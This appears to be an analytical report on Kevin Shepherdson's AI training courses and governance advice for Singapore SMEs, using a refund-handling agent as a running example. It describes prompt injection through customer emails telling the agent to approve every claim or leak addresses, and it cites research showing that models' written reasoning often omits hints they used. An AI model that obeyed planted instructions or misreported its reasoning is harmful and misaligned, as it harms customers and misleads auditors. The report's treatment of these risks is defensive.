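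The first two claims could both be true. If 20% of professionals build with AI and 80% of those builders are non-technical, then non-technical builders make up 16% of all professionals. But Shepherdson gives no source for either figure, and the preview site's summary of the book may be unreliable, since the site misspells his company's name. The 80% figure is also too low to describe the non-technical share of Singapore's workforce. The country had 222,200 technology professionals in 2025, or about 5.4% of everyone employed, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore's digital economy grows by $7.6b in 2025* (2026), so roughly 95% of workers were outside the profession.

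In a 2024 article, Shepherdson reported a productivity gain of 62% and a saving of 26 hours a week. These figures are inconsistent if productivity means output per hour. Someone who produces 62% more per hour can finish 40 hours' work in about 25, which saves 15 hours, not 26. But 26 hours is 62% of a 42-hour week, so the 62% may be the share of time saved.

Either saving would be far above what surveys found around that time. In the United States, users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their work hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. LSE's *AI boosts productivity by the equivalent of one workday per week* (2025) gives an average of 7.5 hours a week, from a global survey of nearly 3,000 workers.

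The Singapore furniture retailer Castlery is a closer comparison with the customer-service example. It built an AI shopping assistant that cut response times by 34% and saved its customer experience team 13% of its time, according to Tan (2026), in *Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at the ATxEnterprise 2026 Opening Ceremony*. That is about five hours in a 40-hour week. Someone who spends nearly all day drafting routine documents might save 26 hours, but employers should not plan on savings that large.

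### Will graduates have anywhere to use their skills?

ASME raised an objection to AI training in the announcement that launched the partnership. It said many SMEs struggle with the cost and complexity of AI, and that without more support, Singapore could train more people than its "AI-enabled workplaces" can absorb. ASME wants trade associations to help the government design and run AI support, including approving and auditing grants. This would give ASME a larger role, but the problem it describes is real.

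AI adoption among Singapore's SMEs rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 and 23.4% in 2025, when adoption among large local companies reached 70.4%. The 2025 figures come from an IMDA report covered in Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026). More than three-quarters of SMEs had still not adopted AI, and an employee who returned to one of them with a diploma might have no budget, data or permission to build anything.

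Workers are well ahead of their employers in using AI. IMDA found that 86% of workers surveyed used AI at work in 2026. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for firms, because it counts workers and large firms employ many people. Still, some of these workers are probably using AI in companies that have not formally adopted it. They need to know what they can safely paste into a chatbot, whether or not their employer builds one.

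ASME's objection therefore applies more strongly to the diploma than to the short courses. A two-day course on checking tools and writing a policy is useful in almost any office, while a 24-day programme in building AI tools is useful only if the employer will use them. The workplace project helps because it gives the student a reason to get the employer's agreement before graduating. Demand may also grow. Tan said that 68% of firms using AI planned to train their workers in it, although at 2025 adoption rates that is only about 16% of all firms.

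There is some evidence that training helps. In the LSE survey, workers with AI training saved 11 hours a week and those without it saved 5. But employers may give training to the people whose jobs benefit most from AI, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

SMU Academy and Straits Interactive do not appear to have published any results on what their graduates did after the courses, such as how many built a tool that their employer still uses. The closest evidence is from a national prompt-design competition that Straits Interactive and ASME organized in 2025. The organizers reported that many entrants could make a working AI app after a short boot camp, but they also reported a growing skills gap. If a boot camp is enough to produce a working app, the longer courses have to justify their cost by teaching people to make one that is reliable and safe.

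## His advice on governing AI in use

Shepherdson's advice on governing AI that an organization already uses centres on the "six Cs", workplace trends that he and his research team forecast for 2025. The six are collection of data, compute power, context window, chain of thought, customisation and control. In December 2025 he reviewed the forecasts and gave more specific advice, mostly for data protection officers and others in compliance and risk management.

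### The six Cs

Shepherdson (2025) published the forecasts in *Generative AI in the Workplace* on 3 January, and by mid-February he had written a separate article on each trend.

Collection of data means using a company's own documents, such as policies and customer correspondence, to get more relevant answers from AI. The company can let a model search the documents or train a small language model on them. In *6Cs Trend 1* (2025), Shepherdson warns that personal data can be included by accident, and describes a retailer that left customers' email addresses and phone numbers in a chatbot's training data. He tells managers to start with one department, anonymize sensitive data and check the AI's answers for bias.

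Small firms can rent compute power, the processing capacity that AI needs, from cloud providers. Shepherdson lists weak security, subscription costs and energy use as risks in *6Cs Trend 2* (2025). He advises firms to choose providers with encryption and access controls, and to monitor their AI's energy use.

A context window is the amount of information a model can process at once. Shepherdson also uses the term in *6Cs Trend 3* (2025) for memory that lasts across conversations. He warns that sensitive information may appear in the AI's answers, and recommends anonymizing data and auditing those answers regularly.

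A model using chain of thought works through a task in written steps before it answers. Shepherdson writes in *6Cs Trend 4* (2025) that this gives "a clear rationale for decisions". He is mainly concerned that poor data will lead to unfair conclusions and that staff will distrust the results, so he recommends tools that explain their answers.

Customisation means adapting AI to a particular department or task. It includes AI agents, which carry out a series of actions in software on a user's behalf. Shepherdson sees risks to privacy and fairness, and in *6Cs Trend 5* (2025) he tells firms to begin with a pilot in one department, write rules for using data and review the results every quarter.

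Control means overseeing AI systems as they do more on their own. In *6Cs Trend 6* (2025), Shepherdson advises even small firms to appoint an AI governance officer or committee, log what their AI systems do and use software that flags possible violations. He recommends Capabara for both customisation and control.

The articles include many success stories, such as a professional services firm that won 25% more clients and a logistics company that cut its costs by 20%. Shepherdson names none of the companies and gives no source for the ten improvements he reports. All ten figures are multiples of five, so they are best read as illustrations.

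According to DPEX Network's *Paving the SME Roadmap for AI Transformation at AI Festival Asia 2025* (2025), Shepherdson also presented the six Cs at the festival, which ASME organized with Singapore's Lifelong Learning Institute. Rajesh Sreenivasan, a technology lawyer on the same panel, said Singapore preferred "cajoling" companies to controlling them. On another panel, Harish Pillay, the chief judge of a prompt-design competition, said some entries had failed because their creators had not tested them against unusual cases, such as prompts written to make an app misbehave. Shepherdson said, "Just because AI allows you to do something doesn't mean you should." He was worried about a tool for recommending medicines and another for analysing tenancy agreements, whose creators lacked expertise in those fields.

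### Finding AI models on laptops

Four ideas in the December review are specific enough to try. Suppose the air-conditioning firm from the earlier sections wants an AI agent to handle refunds for cancelled appointments. The agent would read a customer's email, look up the booking and payment, apply the firm's refund policy and return the money.

The office manager might build a first version on a laptop, using a free downloaded model and a spreadsheet of customer bookings. This could be safer than a clone app, because the data doesn't have to go to an AI company. But the laptop would then hold a copy of the customers' records. If nobody has told the DPO, the firm can't protect that copy or delete anything from it.

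Shepherdson describes this kind of shadow AI as a problem for DPOs but doesn't explain how to find it. The firm could ask staff what they use, promise not to punish them for answering, and check who has exported customer records. It could also search laptops for model files, although a single search may miss a lot. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, points out that staff may quickly create an agent for one task and shut it down just as quickly. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* suggests setting clear limits for employees who use agents and having the DPO work more closely with the head of information security.

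Shepherdson had himself encouraged some of this experimentation. In February 2025 he promoted no-code platforms that let teams design agents without relying on their IT department. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that such easy tools tempt unqualified staff to deploy agents outside their organization's policies. The AEPD wants the managers responsible for operations, technology and quality to help introduce an agent, along with the DPO when appropriate. A ten-person firm may not have all these managers, but it could still require staff to register an agent before giving it real customer data.

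### Clearing what an agent stores

Shepherdson asks how a company can honour a customer's deletion request when an AI system has stored their details in its memory. His answer is "Context Shredding", an automated process that cleans or resets the memory at the end of a session, project or workflow. He adds that a company retiring an AI system must also deal with its conversation logs and any data derived from them. He says leading organizations had begun doing this by late 2025, but he doesn't name them.

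It helps to distinguish memory from the context window, though Shepherdson tends to merge the two. The AEPD explains that a language model has no memory of its own, so developers add it as a separate component. An agent's long-term memory can include facts about a person, records of past events and rules for doing a task. The system's activity logs are another store of data and may contain the same person's details.

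If a customer asked the firm to delete her data, it might therefore have to search the booking database, the agent's memory, the logs and any copies on laptops. The AI provider may have logs as well. Resetting the agent's memory would clear only one of these. The firm might also have to keep some payment records for its accounts, so deleting everything is seldom right.

The legal duty depends on where the customer is. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions. Singapore's PDPA has no general equivalent, but it requires organizations to stop keeping personal data when they no longer need it for legal or business purposes. Clearing an agent's memory would help an organization comply with either law.

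The AEPD's guidance is more detailed than Shepherdson's on making deletion possible. It recommends separating memory by purpose, and where necessary by case and by user, and setting a deletion date for each category of data. If the firm stored each refund separately, it could erase one customer's case without searching through everyone else's. The AEPD also notes that telling an agent in a prompt to ignore stored information is different from switching off its memory, because the information is still there.

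The ICO adds that an agent's memory is worth checking even if nobody asks for deletion, because a false detail in it can affect many later decisions. If the agent wrongly recorded that a customer had already received a refund, it might keep rejecting her claims. The firm would need to correct the record and then review the decisions based on it.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Shepherdson argues that AI agents shift the risk from bad information to bad actions, such as deleting a database. He tells DPOs to work with IT staff to apply least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its job. He also recommends that compliance staff approve an "Agent Charter", a document defining what the agent may and may not do.

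The refund agent's charter could let the agent read bookings and payments, and return up to S$200 to the card the customer used. It could forbid the agent to change bank details, delete records or open links in emails. But the agent may misread or fail to follow its charter, so the firm should set the S$200 limit in its payment system, where the agent cannot override it.

Customers' emails are also a danger, because someone could hide an instruction in one telling the agent to approve every claim or reveal another customer's address. Shepherdson didn't cover this attack, called prompt injection, in his December review, but he and his colleagues mentioned it a month later. The firm could follow Pillay's advice and test the agent with malicious emails before going live.

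The AEPD offers a simple test, the "Rule of 2". An agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision:

- process information from sources the organization does not control
- access sensitive information
- take actions automatically

The refund agent does all three, because it reads emails from anyone, looks up customer records and sends money. Under this rule, a person would have to approve its refunds, however small. The ICO describes a looser arrangement that many current agents allow, in which the user authorizes spending up to a certain amount and the agent asks permission to spend more. The firm should start with the stricter rule, because a spending limit caps the loss from each bad refund but doesn't stop the agent from revealing a customer's address.

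Approval helps only if the person approving has the time and information to disagree. The AEPD says a supervisor also needs the authority to change the outcome and enough training to judge it. An office manager who clicks "approve" on 80 refunds in ten minutes will probably miss the bad ones.

### Keeping reasoning that an auditor can inspect

Shepherdson writes that if an AI system's advice leads a company to break the law, the company must be able to prove why the system gave that advice. He recommends "Auditable Logic", in which the company's instructions to the agent specify the steps to follow, the checks to make and when to involve a human. Auditors and data protection officers can then review the agent's reasoning for bias and mistakes. He also mentions ways to show auditors this reasoning while hiding it from ordinary users.

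For a refund, the firm might instruct the agent to find the booking, confirm that the customer cancelled at least 24 hours ahead, check for an earlier refund and pass any dispute to the manager. Writing these steps down is useful because it makes the firm decide what its policy is. The reasoning the agent writes as it works is weaker evidence, because it may leave out what influenced the decision.

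Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave AI models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the rates for newer ones may differ. But R1 is one of three models that Shepherdson cites as examples of the new reasoning ability, and an auditor who read its reasoning would usually have found no mention of the hint it had used.

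The refund agent might reject a claim because the customer's email was rude, then write that she had cancelled too late. If she really had cancelled late, the written reasoning would look correct. The firm could test for this by resubmitting the same claim several times with a polite email and comparing the results.

A record of what the agent did is better evidence than its explanation. The firm could save the booking the agent retrieved, the version of the policy it used, the refund it proposed and who approved it. An auditor could then compare the cancellation time with the policy without relying on the agent's account. In February 2025, Shepherdson recommended logging AI systems' actions, which is stronger advice than his later emphasis on reasoning. The AEPD also suggests that administrators program the main steps of a process themselves and leave only the details to the AI. The firm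 could use ordinary software to check the 24-hour rule every time, since a model might skip it.

Keeping these records conflicts with clearing the agent's memory, and Shepherdson does not explain how to do both. The AEPD notes that logs can protect people by making an agent's actions traceable, but can also become a new collection of personal data. It recommends replacing names in the logs with codes and deleting entries after a set period. The firm could wipe the agent's memory after each refund and keep a short coded record until the period for disputes has passed.

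Shepherdson also recommends "Guardrail Models", small AI models that check a larger model's output for personal data, harmful content or breaches of the rules. The ICO likewise says that organizations may need AI to supervise their agents, but that it is unclear whether they will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively.

### Who is responsible?

The regulators broadly support Shepherdson's advice. The ICO compares controls on an agent's access to personal data with the principle of least privilege, and the AEPD recommends limiting both memory and access to tools. However, Inside Privacy points out that the ICO's report is not formal guidance. In May, the ICO (2026) said it planned to produce dedicated guidance on agents during 2026/27.

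Singapore published a governance framework for agents on 22 January 2026, five weeks after Shepherdson's review. The government called it the first in the world to guide companies comprehensively on deploying agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework starts with assessing and limiting risks. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update in May added advice on agents from outside suppliers, systems of several agents and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily).

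The framework also covers the people who use agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that some users mainly need to know an agent's limits and have a human to contact, while others need training. For the refund agent, customers would be in the first group and the office manager in the second.

The ICO says members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to maintain controls on an agent or fix its problems, so suppliers should build in good governance before they sell it. The air-conditioning firm is still responsible for how its agent uses personal data, as is any organization that deploys one. But Shepherdson's review has a gap, because it is mostly about what the organization's own staff should do. A small firm can't add a log or a spending limit to a product that doesn't support one, so it should ask the supplier for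 these features before buying.

### When the EU AI Act applies

In December 2025 Shepherdson wrote that the EU AI Act "fully applies from August 2026", and he and his colleagues repeated the date in January. The date was wrong even under the original timetable. An earlier version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gave 2 August 2027 as the date for the full roll-out.

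On 19 November 2025, four weeks before his review, the Commission had also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as analysing CVs or assessing loan applications, until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, made the delay law. The table compares the original dates with those in the European Commission's current timetable.

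| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Shepherdson should have mentioned the proposed delay, though he could not have known it would pass. The mistake matters most for companies that use AI in hiring or lending, which now have 16 more months to prepare. An agent that refunds cancelled appointments is unlikely to count as high-risk, so if the firm had customers in the EU, the transparency rules would be more relevant.

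### How he graded his own forecasts

Shepherdson's review presents all six January forecasts as successes. He says the first came true "faster than expected" and calls part of it "spot on". But the forecasts included no numbers or thresholds by which they could clearly have failed. It is hard to say, for instance, what would have disproved the prediction that the need for control would "intensify".

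Shepherdson's more specific forecasts look less impressive. In January, he predicted that organizations would use small models trained solely on their own data. He calls this "spot on" and cites small firms' use of GPT-5-nano and local versions of DeepSeek R1, but both are general-purpose models that other companies trained. Firms may well have wanted cheaper models, as he says, but that is a different prediction.

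He also forecast that chain of thought would make AI's reasoning transparent. When he restated the prediction in December, he left this out and warned instead that "black box" reasoning creates legal liability, which suggests that the reasoning had not become transparent as he forecast.

The review's only usage figure is Shepherdson's report that reasoning models handled more than half of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many AI models. This supports his view that such models had become popular, but OpenRouter's customers are not a representative sample of workplaces. On agents, he wrote in December that departments had moved from chatting with AI to "assigning it jobs". Six weeks later, he and his colleagues wrote that agents were "not yet widely adopted" and called 2025 a year of experimentation.

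### Five trends for 2026

Shepherdson, Toh and colleagues (2026), in *Building the AI-Enabled Enterprise*, drew their forecasts for 2026 from client projects, workshops, conversations with business leaders and published research. Alvin Toh, Celine Chew and Pillay, by then an adviser to Straits Interactive, were the co-authors. They predicted that organizations would:

1. move from basic AI skills to the broader capability that Shepherdson teaches
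2. need "AI bilingualists" to work alongside agents
3. pay for AI from several departments' budgets, not only IT's
4. use AI mainly to assist people instead of replacing them
5. face mandatory AI governance as breaches increased and regulation tightened

The first three extend the advice on controls to staffing and budgets. The co-authors report that early adopters have appointed an "AI Product Owner" or "AI Lead" within business units to oversee agents. At the air-conditioning firm, this would probably be the office manager, who would need paid time to review refunds and update the policy. If the firm budgeted only for software, it might have nobody with time to do this work.

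The fifth trend is less certain for a small Singapore firm. The co-authors rely mainly on the EU AI Act. Singapore's framework for agents is guidance, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard they recommend for managing AI, is voluntary. The PDPA already requires the firm to govern personal data, but no general law requires it to write an agent charter. The co-authors' warning about free AI tools and AI features built into existing software is more immediately useful, because a supplier may add such a feature after the firm has finished its checks.

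The fourth trend changes the advice most. Shepherdson and colleagues tell companies to make assistance the default and to reserve full automation for processes they understand well, can audit and can recover from if something goes wrong. They say companies that do this see faster adoption and greater trust, but they provide no data comparing these companies with others. The advice is still sensible, and like the AEPD's rule, it starts with the agent preparing each refund and the manager sending it.

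If the manager agreed with almost every proposed refund for several months, the firm might consider automating the simple ones. It could replace customers' emails with a form asking for the booking number, so that nobody could hide instructions in a message. But ordinary software could then check the cancellation time and return the money, so the firm might not need an AI agent for routine refunds.
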